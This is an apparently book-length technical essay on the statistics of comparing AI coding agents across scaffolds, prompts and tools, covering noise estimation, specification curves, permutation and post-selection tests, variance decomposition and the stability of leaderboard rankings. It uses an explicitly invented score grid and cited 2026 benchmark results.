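In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run, partly because of a 0.300 advantage on one task. After three repeats of each configuration, the lead no longer supported any claim about them.

The easiest way to estimate the noise is to look at how often each task changes its outcome. If p̂ᵢ is the share of r repeats in which the agent solved task i, the variance of the score from one pass through n tasks is

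σ² = (1/n²) × Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × r/(r − 1).

With three repeats, a task that always succeeds or always fails adds nothing to the sum, and a task with mixed results adds 1/3. If 30 of 100 tasks have mixed results, σ is √10/100, or 3.2 pp. The standard error is 3.2/√3 = 1.8 pp for the average of three passes and 2.6 pp for the difference between two such averages. These errors cover only noise on the chosen 100 tasks. A claim that extends to other similar tasks needs a wider margin, because another 100 might have favoured a different set-up.

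This method is better than comparing the three total scores. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on making programs faster, the standard deviation of the total score over three rounds ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points across eight agents. Some of that range may be luck, because with only three totals per agent, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

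The formula assumes that the runs are independent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists retry rules, timeouts and external services among the sources of variation, and a service outage can spoil many runs at once. Evaluators should therefore randomize the order of runs across specifications. If they run one scaffold on Monday and another on Tuesday, a provider problem on one of those days will look like a difference between the scaffolds. Total scores that vary much more than the formula predicts are a sign that a problem affected many runs at once.

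The noise also determines how many repeats a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each specification needs about 15.7 × σ²/δ² repeats. With σ = 1.5 pp, typical of the 500-task runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2 pp difference takes nine repeats per specification, and detecting a 1 pp difference takes 36. With σ = 3.2 pp on 100 tasks, three repeats per specification can reliably detect only differences of about 7 pp or more between two single specifications.

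Average effects are easier to measure because the full grid reuses every run. Each scaffold appears in four of the 12 specifications, so comparing two scaffolds on one model uses 12 passes for each and can detect an average difference of about 3.6 pp. Comparing the two prompts uses 18 passes for each and can detect an average difference of about 3 pp. An evaluator who changed one setting at a time from a single baseline would need many more runs to match this precision.

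### An invented example

The following scores are invented examples that later sections use to show how to analyse a grid. Each score is the average of three repeats on the same 100 tasks.

| Specification | Scaffold | Prompt | Tools | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 42 | 36 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 47 | 40 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 37 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 45 | 41 |
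| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 48 | 43 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 55 | 47 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 46 | 44 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 52 | 48 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 44 | 45 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| 11 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 43 | 47 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 49 | 54 |

Model A leads with the first two scaffolds and model B with the third. If about 30 tasks have mixed results in every cell, each score has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so several of the gaps between the models are small enough to be noise.

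## Drawing the curve and testing it as a whole

In the invented grid, subtracting model B's score from model A's in each specification gives 12 differences. The specification curve plots these differences as a row of dots, sorted from lowest to highest. The table below lists them in percentage points (pp), with the panel of choices beneath.

| Specification | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
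|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A − B (pp)** | −5 | −4 | −2 | −1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +4 | +5 | +6 | +7 | +8 |
| Scaffold 1 | | | | | | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | |
| Scaffold 2 | | | | | ● | | | ● | ● | | | ● |
| Scaffold 3 | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | | | |
| Prompt 1 | | | ● | ● | | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Prompt 2 | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| Tools 1 | | ● | | ● | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | | |
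| Tools 2 | ● | | ● | | | | ● | ● | | | ● | ● |

The median difference is +3.5 pp, the mean is +2.25 pp, and A leads in 8 of the 12 specifications. Unlike these summaries, the panel shows how much the difference depends on the scaffold. A's average lead is 5.0 pp with scaffold 1 and 4.75 pp with scaffold 2, while B leads by an average of 3.0 pp with scaffold 3, so the median doesn't describe any scaffold well. Prompt 1 suits A better than prompt 2 does with every scaffold. The tools show no clear pattern.

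Sorting makes any set of noisy results slope upwards, so the slope alone is not evidence that the choices matter. If about 30 tasks have mixed results in every cell, as assumed earlier, run-to-run noise gives each difference a standard error of 2.6 pp. Even if A's true lead were the same in all 12 specifications, the lowest and highest dots would be about 8 pp apart on average, compared with 13 pp in the example. Error bars on the dots help readers compare the spread with the noise.

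A large multiverse has too many estimates to plot them all. Simonsohn and colleagues plotted 300 of their 1,728 hurricane specifications: the 50 with the highest estimates, the 50 with the lowest and a random 200 of the rest. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more for storms with feminine names. The panel showed that only about twenty specifications had the unusual combination of choices needed for a negative estimate.

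### Why counting significant results is not a test

Testing the curve as a whole is better than testing each of the 12 differences and counting how many are significant. Let dᵢ be A's success rate on task i minus B's. The standard error of the average difference over n tasks is about √(Σdᵢ²)/n. If the models get opposite results on 20 of the 100 tasks and identical results on the rest, this is (√20)/100, or 4.5 pp. It is larger than 2.6 pp because it also accounts for chance in which tasks are in the benchmark.

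With 20 such tasks, a lead of 8 pp means that A alone solved 14 and B alone solved 6. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to +17 pp (p = .07, or .12 with an exact test). So even the largest difference in the grid is not clearly distinguishable from zero, and none of the 12 specifications is significant. That doesn't show that the models are equally good, because each separate test could easily miss a real difference of several points.

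A high count can mislead too, because specifications that share the same tasks give correlated results. Suppose the models are equally good and the differences between them are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two specifications. The number of specifications in which A leads is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. One model leads in all 12 about 15% of the time (2 of the 13 possible counts), compared with 0.05% if the specifications were independent. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 happens 77% of the time.

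Published multiverse analyses sometimes overlook this. *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis* summarises 576 analyses for each effect. It checks whether more than 5% of the analyses are significant with a binomial test, which assumes they are independent. For a group of 288 analyses, the threshold is about 7.6%.

That threshold is probably far too low. specr's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to software for these analyses, includes an example with 24 specifications in which the data are shuffled to remove any real effect. In 95% of the simulated curves, between 0 and 9 of the 24 specifications were still significant. A binomial test would have treated 4 as evidence of an effect. The right threshold depends on how strongly the specifications are correlated, so a formula that ignores the correlation can't provide it.

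### The joint test

Simonsohn and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the whole curve as one result. For a study with random assignment, their test works as follows:

1. Run every specification on the real data and summarise the curve in a single number.
2. Shuffle the variable of interest, such as the hurricanes' names, and leave everything else in place. Any remaining link between names and deaths is now due to chance.
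3. Run every specification on the shuffled data and calculate the same number.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of shuffled datasets with a number at least as extreme as the real one. Exact ties count as half.

Every shuffled dataset goes through the same specifications as the real one, so the shuffled curves reproduce the correlations between them.

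Simonsohn and colleagues suggest three numbers for step 1: the median estimate, the share of estimates with the "dominant sign" (whichever sign most of them have), and the share that have the dominant sign and are also significant. Tests based on these numbers can give different results. In a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, employers received fictitious CVs, some of them with distinctively Black names. Those applicants got fewer callbacks in all 90 specifications, but the test based on the dominant sign gave p = .125. With ties counted as half, this means a quarter of the shuffled datasets also had all 90 estimates on the same side of zero. The other two tests both gave p < .002, with a median estimate of 3.1 pp fewer callbacks and 85 of the 90 estimates significant.

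The same experiment had also suggested that applicants with Black names gained less from a better CV. The median gave p = .030 for this effect, while the other two statistics gave .13 and .162. Picking the most favourable of the three after seeing the results adds a researcher degree of freedom, so the choice belongs in the plan.

The joint test can work even when the individual tests are unreliable. In simulations for a later version of their paper, Simonsohn and colleagues analysed data with no real effect using five regressions whose assumptions the data violated. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, while the joint test, which used resampled data, gave one about 5% of the time.

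Shuffling doesn't suit studies without random assignment. For these, Simonsohn and colleagues subtract the estimated effect from the outcome in every specification, then draw new samples from the altered data. Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2022) show in *Post-Selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)* that this fails in logistic regression, the usual model for pass-or-fail outcomes. On the scale where the subtraction takes place, a failure is minus infinity and a pass is plus infinity, so subtracting any finite amount changes neither and the effect stays in the data. Most agent benchmarks record passes and failures, so evaluators need a version of the test based on shuffling.

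### Swapping the models' labels

When two models attempt the same tasks in the same specifications, an evaluator can shuffle their labels:

1. For each task i and specification c, calculate dᵢ(c), which is A's success rate over the repeats minus B's.
2. Toss a coin for each task. If it lands heads, swap the labels A and B for that task in all 12 specifications at once, which reverses the sign of its 12 differences.
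3. Recalculate the average difference in each specification, then the median of the 12 averages and the share with the dominant sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. The p-value for the median is the share of relabelled grids whose median is at least as far from zero as the real one. Do the same for the share with the dominant sign.

Each relabelled grid has the differences D*(c) = (1/n) Σ sᵢdᵢ(c), where sᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The same sᵢ must apply in every specification. Drawing separate signs for each specification would treat the specifications as independent and usually make the p-value too small.

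Related tasks, such as several from one code repository, should also share a coin flip. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) uses the same idea for grouped data. It reduces each group to a summary before flipping any signs, so observations within a group don't count as independent evidence.

This test needs results for individual tasks, which the invented grid doesn't have. Assuming 20 disagreements per specification and a correlation of 0.5, as before, gives a rough answer. Relabelled medians would then have a standard deviation of about 3.3 pp, and the observed median of +3.5 pp would give p ≈ .3. The 8-to-4 split would give p ≈ .77. Neither result supports a claim that A is better overall.

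With 400 tasks and the same pattern of results, the standard deviation would halve and the median would give p ≈ .04. Adding specifications on the same 100 tasks would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard deviation of about 3.2 pp.

The null hypothesis is that the two models are interchangeable, meaning that for a task from the same source, any pattern of results across the 12 specifications would be just as likely with the model labels swapped. This is stricter than saying A's average lead is zero. If A is better with one scaffold and B with another, the models are not interchangeable, but their leads may cancel out and leave the median near zero. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show the models are equivalent.

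Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the models differ somewhere in the grid, but not where or by how much. It also doesn't show that A leads in every specification, which requires the dominance tests in the next section. The result doesn't extend to other scaffolds or prompts, because the test shuffles labels and keeps the 12 specifications fixed. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) describes a related problem in surveys of AI personas. It shows that two standard tests for paired data, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, are invalid in a model of such surveys that allows for variation in prompts.

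A joint test can't correct for a badly chosen multiverse, either. The developers of specr long hesitated to add a joint test because of Del Giudice and Gangestad's argument about padding. They added it after frequent requests, but still worry that people will misuse it.

### Choosing a specification afterwards

Suppose the evaluator wants to report the specification with the 8 pp lead. A separate test of that specification is misleading, because the evaluator chose it for its large difference. Girardi and colleagues developed PIMA, short for post-selection inference in multiverse analysis, to correct for this choice. It flips the signs of each observation's contributions together in all specifications, much like the label swap. The correction has three steps:

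1. Divide each specification's difference by its standard error.
2. In each relabelled grid, record the largest of these values, ignoring signs.
3. For each real specification, calculate the share of relabelled grids whose largest value is at least as big as its own. This is its adjusted p-value.

Under the same rough assumptions, the p-value for the 8 pp lead rises from .07 to about .4. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, would raise it to about .9. Bonferroni is much harsher because it doesn't account for the correlation between specifications.

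An evaluator can look at all the adjusted p-values and then pick a specification without raising the risk of a false positive above the chosen level. PIMA can also give a lower limit on the share of specifications with a real effect, sometimes even when it can't identify which ones they are. These guarantees require the evaluator to fix a list of reasonable specifications before the analysis. They are exact only for large samples, though Girardi and colleagues report good error control in simulations with small samples.

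### Splitting up the variation

Judging by the panel, the scaffold seems to matter most to the comparison. This can be measured by splitting the variation in the 12 differences between the choices. The squared distances of the differences from their mean of 2.25 pp add up to 204.25. Each option's contribution to its choice's share is the squared distance of the option's average difference from 2.25, multiplied by the number of specifications that use the option.

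| Source | Average A − B for each option (pp) | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 5.00, 4.75, −3.00 | 4 × (2.75² + 2.50² + 5.25²) = 165.50 | 81% |
| Prompt | 3.83, 0.67 | 6 × (1.583² + 1.583²) ≈ 30.08 | 15% |
| Tools | 1.83, 2.67 | 6 × (0.417² + 0.417²) ≈ 2.08 | 1% |
| Remainder | | 204.25 − 165.50 − 30.08 − 2.08 ≈ 6.58 | 3% |

The shares add up without overlap because the grid is complete, so every option for one choice appears equally often with every option for the others. The remainder combines run-to-run noise with any interactions between the choices.

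These shares describe the gap between the models, not their scores. Tools account for only 1% because they help both models about equally. The second set of tools raises A's average score by 5.8 pp and B's by 5.0 pp, so tools still matter a lot for getting a high score.

Noise also inflates the shares. With a standard error of 2.6 pp per difference, noise adds about 6.7 to the sum of squares for each independent comparison, or about 13 for the three scaffolds, 7 for the two prompts, 7 for the two sets of tools and 47 for the remainder. The scaffold effect is far above its noise level, the prompt effect is only moderately above it (p ≈ .03), and the tool effect is no larger than noise would produce. Real data would almost certainly have a larger remainder than 6.58, since the invented scores are unusually tidy.

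### From these scaffolds to scaffolds in general

The 81% describes three particular scaffolds. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats such conditions as a sample from a larger set and estimates how much a result would change with a different sample. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies it to AI evaluations. In a simplified form of his model, a score averaged over N tasks, K set-ups and R repeats has the variance

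V(task)/N + V(set-up)/K + V(task × set-up)/(NK) + V(rerun)/(NKR).

Here V(task) is the variance between tasks, V(set-up) is the variance between set-ups, V(task × set-up) reflects how far particular set-ups suit particular tasks, and V(rerun) is run-to-run noise. Adding tasks shrinks every term except V(set-up)/K. An evaluator who uses one set-up and ignores that term will get narrower intervals as they add tasks, but those intervals may be centred some way from the average over set-ups.

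Messing shows this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He had three judge models score the answers with five prompts. The usual 95% interval, from one judge and one prompt, performed reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the invented grid, where A's average lead with the three scaffolds is 5.0, 4.75 and −3.0 pp. If we treat the scaffolds as a random sample of similar ones, the mean lead is 2.25 pp and the standard deviation is 4.5 pp, so the standard error is 4.5/√3 = 2.6 pp. With only three scaffolds, the 95% interval for A's average lead over all similar scaffolds runs from about −9 to +14 pp. Adding tasks would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the scaffolds.

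Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the largest sources of variance, and then a "decision study", which uses the formula to predict the precision of other designs. Evaluators should run their own pilot because the main sources of variance differed between benchmarks in his results. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which models judge other models' answers, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72.2% of the variance and all the prompt-related terms together for 2.7%.

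One bad prompt could have reversed the MMLU result. Messing left out a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of the responses to it were cut off. If he had kept it and marked those responses wrong, the prompt-related share of the variance would have been 70%. A variance share therefore depends on the choice of options as much as a median does.

For agents, Messing treats different scaffolds as different prompts. He reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The leaderboard's published intervals, which reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After he allowed for variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

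The size of the scaffold term makes this plausible. How well a model suits a given scaffold varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 pp. For the difference between two models in one scaffold, the standard deviation is √2 × 3.5 = 4.9 pp, which alone gives a 95% margin of nearly 10 pp. Averaging over six scaffolds would reduce the margin to about 4 pp. Neighbours on a leaderboard are the hardest to separate, though, and models far apart could still differ clearly.

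The weak point is treating scaffolds as a random sample, since nobody draws them at random and many copy ideas from one another. Messing also requires prompt variants to measure the same ability, with the same answer format and level of reasoning. Two scaffolds with different tools may not meet that requirement. The resulting interval is a reasonable warning about how far one scaffold's result generalises, but its exact width is less reliable.

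Small studies may also fail to estimate reliability at all. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.251 for five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Hardy and colleagues had far more data. Their decision study projects that, for ranking models on agent tasks in general, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

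### A specification curve for prompts

Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, apply specification curves to language models acting as survey respondents. Their method, Prompt Specification Curve Analysis, treats the prompt and the settings around it as the researcher's choices. They varied the model, persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of examples. This produced a multiverse of 2,592 cells across six models, from which they used 600 specifications. The models answered three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a survey of voters.

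They measured whether the simulated answers reproduced the divide between the parties. The divide had the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications on the three items (p < .0001 for each). The threshold for this share was about 49% in a permutation test, so the direction is robust to the choice of prompt.

The method takes the list of defensible specifications, the share of results in one direction and the permutation test from Simonsohn and colleagues, but most of its choices are run choices. Crainic and colleagues also calculate η², the share of variance due to each choice, as in the scaffold example above, and test whether one choice matters more than another. On gun control, η² was 0.160 for the framing of the question and 0.065 for the model (p = .008). On the other items, the model mattered most.

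That p-value is only approximate, because Crainic and colleagues used Fisher's r-to-z test. The standard form of that test compares correlations from separate samples, but both shares come from the same specifications. It's also debatable whether framing belongs in the multiverse, since two framings of a question about guns may measure different opinions, which would make them nonequivalent options.

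An evaluator could use the same design for agents by replacing the survey answers with task results and the partisan divide with the gap between two models, though each specification would cost much more.

A specification curve can't reveal an error that all its specifications share. Crainic and colleagues could check for such an error in the survey by comparing the simulated answers with those of real voters, which few agent benchmarks allow. Nearly all the specifications agreed on the direction of the divide between the parties, but on the well-posed items the models typically exaggerated its size by a factor of 1.71 to 2.17.

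## Testing whether one model beats another across set-ups

In early September 2026, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released new models within days of each other, each with a score on DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) collects the launch figures: 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. At face value, Muse Spark is the best coding model of the four and Fable is well behind.

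These numbers come from more than one experiment. Google and Meta took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard, and OpenAI's launch table repeats all of Anthropic's comparison figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0. Marie doesn't object to reusing a published score if the set-up is the same, but the set-ups clearly differ elsewhere in the announcements. On AutomationBench, another agent benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scores 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 19.6% and 46.7%. Each model's two scores are for nominally the same test, yet the gap between them is about three times Muse Spark's 8-point lead over Fable.

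Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports the opposite order for Fable and GPT-6 Astra on a company's benchmark of ten tasks from private business software. Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, comes first with 38.8%, and GPT-6 Astra comes second. This isn't strong evidence either, because a different ten tasks could easily reverse the order again, even with 640 runs split evenly among eight pairs of model and scaffold (80 each).

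According to Future AGI's *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators separates controlled comparisons, in which the systems share scaffolds, from claims about the best each system can do. The launch tables mix the two. At most, they support a claim about four products, each in one poorly described set-up. To show that Muse Spark beats Fable across set-ups, Meta would have to define "beats" and run both models in the same set-ups.

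### A ladder of claims

Let D(c) = s(A, c) − s(B, c) be model A's lead over model B in specification c. Here are six things "A beats B" could mean, with the result of each in the invented grid of 12 specifications, ignoring noise for now.

| Claim | Condition | Invented grid |
|---|---|---|
| A wins in every specification | D(c) > 0 for every c | False: B wins all four with scaffold 3 |
| A dominates B | D(c) ≥ 0 for every c, and D(c) > 0 for at least one | False, for the same reason |
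| A's scores stochastically dominate B's | A's kth-highest score is at least B's kth-highest for every k, and higher for at least one | True |
| A wins on average | The mean of D(c) is above 0 | True: 46.75% to 44.5% |
| A's best beats B's best | max s(A, c) > max s(B, c) | True: 55% to 54% |
| A wins in most specifications | D(c) > 0 in more than half | True: 8 of 12 |

A model that wins in every specification also meets all the other conditions. Stochastic dominance (first-order stochastic dominance, in full) means that A reaches any given score in at least as many specifications as B does. In the grid, for example, A reaches 45% in eight specifications and B in six. Dominance guarantees that A has the higher average and that A's best score is no lower than B's.

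Stochastic dominance doesn't guarantee that model A beats model B in most set-ups. Suppose A scores 60, 40 and 50 in three set-ups, and B scores 39, 49 and 59 in the same three. A's scores stochastically dominate B's because, ranked from highest to lowest, A's 60, 50 and 40 each exceed B's 59, 49 and 39. But B scores higher in the second and third set-ups.

This happens because stochastic dominance ignores which set-up produced each score. In the grid, it compares A's 55% from scaffold 2 with B's 54% from scaffold 3. That is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which set-up they will use. Someone whose company already uses scaffold 3 should choose B, which scores higher there with both prompts and both sets of tools. A is better without exception only on scaffolds 1 and 2.

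A developer can easily skew a best-against-best comparison by searching harder for its own model's best set-up. According to the newsletter AI Realist, Moonshot ran its model Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 only in Moonshot's own scaffold, where it scored 88.3%, but listed each competitor's best score across scaffolds. This favours the competitors, because trying more scaffolds could have raised K3's best score but not lowered it. But K3 scored 85.0% when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran it in the firm's own scaffold, so the best score may not be much use to people who work with a different one.

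For a real grid, there is *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which tests three models in the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Each model attempted the same 15 tasks once per scaffold. The scores work out to these numbers of solved tasks:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
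| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Sonnet beats Haiku in every scaffold and GPT-4o in all but one, where they tie. GPT-4o beats Haiku in two scaffolds, ties in one and loses in one. But most of these gaps are a single task, and the paper puts the noise in a single run at 0.133, or two tasks. Sonnet may well be the best of the three, but this grid can't establish that it dominates the others.

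### Testing for a win everywhere, or somewhere

To claim that A wins in every specification, an evaluator has to rule out the possibility that A fails to win in at least one. The intersection-union test does this by testing each specification separately at the usual significance level. The evaluator makes the claim only if every test is significant, so the overall p-value is the largest of the separate ones.

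This procedure needs no correction for running many tests. Suppose the claim is false because A has no real lead in some specification. The evaluator can make the false claim only if the test in that specification succeeds by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time when testing at the 5% level. Requiring the other tests to succeed as well cannot make the mistake more likely, however strongly the specifications are correlated.

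If every test must succeed, a true claim will often fail. Suppose A is better in all 12 specifications, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the tests were independent, all 12 would succeed only 7% of the time. With the correlation of 0.5 between specifications assumed earlier for the grid, all 12 would succeed about 35% of the time.

Across the full grid, the claim fails because A trails in four specifications. It isn't well supported for scaffolds 1 and 2 alone either, because A's smallest lead with them is 2 percentage points (specification 7), with a standard error of about 4.5 points. The one-sided p-value for that lead is .33, which is also the p-value for all eight specifications together. Limiting the claim to those two scaffolds would also be a forking path, since the evaluator would have picked them after seeing that A did well with them.

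Dominance needs a slightly different test, because it allows ties and no experiment can show that a lead is exactly zero. The evaluator can fix a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and show that A trails B by no more than that in every specification. A must also be better than B in at least one specification.

To claim that one model is better in at least one set-up, the evaluator has to correct for multiple tests, because one lucky result is enough to make the claim. If the models are equally good, 12 independent tests at the 5% level will give at least one significant difference 46% of the time. If the tests have a correlation of 0.5, this still happens about a third of the time. Girardi and colleagues developed a correction that suits this case.

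### How many tasks a 3-point lead needs

Suppose that two models get opposite results on a share f of the tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of δ at the 5% level in one specification, an evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × f/δ²

tasks. If the models disagree on 20% of the tasks, as assumed for the grid, detecting a 3-point lead takes 7.85 × 0.2/0.03² ≈ 1,740 tasks. If they disagree on only 10%, it takes about 870. An 80% chance of showing a 3-point lead in all 12 specifications, again with 20% disagreement and a correlation of 0.5, would take about 3,200.

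Few agent benchmarks are close to that size. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a uniform set-up for testing all models on SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. If two models disagree on 20% of tasks, that is enough to detect a lead of about 4.6 points. DeepSWE v1.1 has 113 tasks, according to Future AGI, which is enough to detect a lead of about 12 points at the same rate of disagreement. If the September launches used that version, Muse Spark leads GPT-6 Astra by one or two tasks and Fable by about nine. The lead over Fable is about 8 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 16, assuming that both companies used the same set-up.

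An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better on one particular set of tasks can use repeats instead. With 100 tasks and the noise assumed for the grid (3.2 points per pass), 18 repeats per model would be enough to detect a 3-point difference.

### Whether rankings survive a change of set-up

Scores can change a lot without changing the order of the models. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored roughly twice as high in Meta's table as in Anthropic's, but Opus 5 was ahead in both. If rankings usually stay the same across set-ups, evaluators can worry less about the set-up when they only want to know which model is better.

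The study people cite for this is *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which analysed results from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Its aim was to save money by running agents on only some of the tasks. In the relevant test, Ndzomga held out all the agents that used one scaffold, used the other agents to choose a subset of tasks and fit a prediction formula, then tried to predict the held-out agents' full results.

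The order of the agents was much easier to predict than their scores. With the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the rank correlation between predicted and actual order was 0.92, and Kendall's τ was 0.80, which means that 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. R² for the scores was only 0.65, compared with 0.90 when Ndzomga left out single agents instead of whole scaffolds. If a new scaffold adds ten points to every agent's score, a formula fitted on the old scaffolds will still order the agents correctly, even though it gets every score wrong.

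This is good evidence that a benchmark can rank agents with fewer tasks. It is much weaker evidence that models keep their order when the scaffold changes, because Ndzomga ranked whole systems and didn't compare the ranking of models under one scaffold with their ranking under another. Seven of the eight benchmarks also had only two scaffolds. Some agreement was guaranteed because the prediction used some of the same runs as the result it was meant to predict. Averaged over all the ways of choosing tasks, τ was 0.73, which leaves about one pair in seven in the wrong order. The misordered pairs are probably mostly close ones, which are the pairs people argue about.

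Ndzomga recommends running only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, which cuts the number of tasks by 44–70%. This would save money when comparing two models if both always get the same result on the dropped tasks. That is doubtful for two new frontier models, because their results may differ only on the hardest tasks.

The agreement between scaffolds that Hardy and colleagues estimated is more direct evidence. Using the same terms as before, with V(model × task) for how far particular models suit particular tasks, V(rest) for leftover noise and n for the number of tasks, their "inter-scaffold reliability" is

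[V(model) + V(model × task)/n] / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(fit) + V(rest)/n].

This measure is 1 if two scaffolds always rank the models identically. It ranges from 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard to 0.151 on Online Mind2Web. The lower estimate is very rough (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) because it is based on two scaffolds, but the range across benchmarks is hard to reconcile with a general rule that rankings are stable.

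The models near the top are the hardest to rank. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) audits 254 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and compares, task by task, neighbouring entries at the top of the leaderboard. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly. Some entries may still be better than others, because 500 tasks can't reliably detect a lead below about 5.6 points when two entries get different results on 20% of the tasks. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve a scaffold, five models worked in both OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Seven of the ten pairs of models differed clearly, and the models that changed rank between the two set-ups were mainly those in the middle.

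In Messing's data for Terminal-Bench 2.0, the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 4.9 points across scaffolds. This gives a rough idea of how large a lead must be for the ranking to hold across scaffolds. If the variation is roughly normal, a model with an average lead of 3 points is behind in about 27% of scaffolds, and one with an average lead of 10 points is behind in about 2%. Testing on more tasks would not change these figures. A model with a 3-point average lead would be ahead in all of three unrelated scaffolds only 39% of the time.

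### Rankings of scaffolds and rankings of models

People sometimes mistake evidence about rankings of scaffolds for evidence about rankings of models. A machine-written summary of Korolev's *Fryday #8* (2026) reports an experiment with ten coding scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro. GLM-5.2 scored 23.2% in its worst scaffold and 52.4% in its best, while Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored 15.2% and 36.0%. The correlation between the scaffold rankings for the two models was −0.05. The summary concludes from this that the scaffold "can entirely reshuffle model rankings".

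The correlation means that the best scaffolds for GLM were no more likely than the others to be good for Gemma. GLM could still have beaten Gemma in all ten scaffolds. Suppose model A scores 30, 40 and 50 in three scaffolds and model B scores 20, 10 and 15. The correlation between their scaffold rankings is −0.5, but A wins every time. If B scores 20, 41 and 60 instead, the scaffolds rank in the same order for both models, but B beats A in two of them.

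The correlation is also imprecise. With ten scaffolds, a 95% interval around −0.05 runs from roughly −0.65 to +0.6, so the two rankings could agree fairly well. In Zheng and colleagues' data, one scaffold, Hermes Agent, had the highest average score with all three models. Liu and Han found no consistent winner on their 45 hard tasks. Each of their three scaffolds came first with two of the seven models, and two tied for first with the seventh. Their scaffolds' average scores were so close that much of the ranking was probably noise. Noise is a less likely explanation in the ten-scaffold experiment, where the best and worst scaffolds were 29 points apart for GLM and 21 for Gemma.

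A low correlation gives someone choosing a scaffold good reason to test it with the model they will use. To find out whether model rankings change across scaffolds, an evaluator has to compare the models within each one.

### Separating the model's ability from the scaffold's

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate the contributions of model and scaffold separately. They use item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates how able each candidate is and how hard each question is. In their version, the probability that model m in scaffold s solves task j is

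P = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ),

where θₘ is the model's ability, θₛ is the scaffold's, βⱼ is the difficulty of the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability. This makes it possible to combine leaderboards that have few agents in common, because the same models and scaffolds turn up in different pairings.

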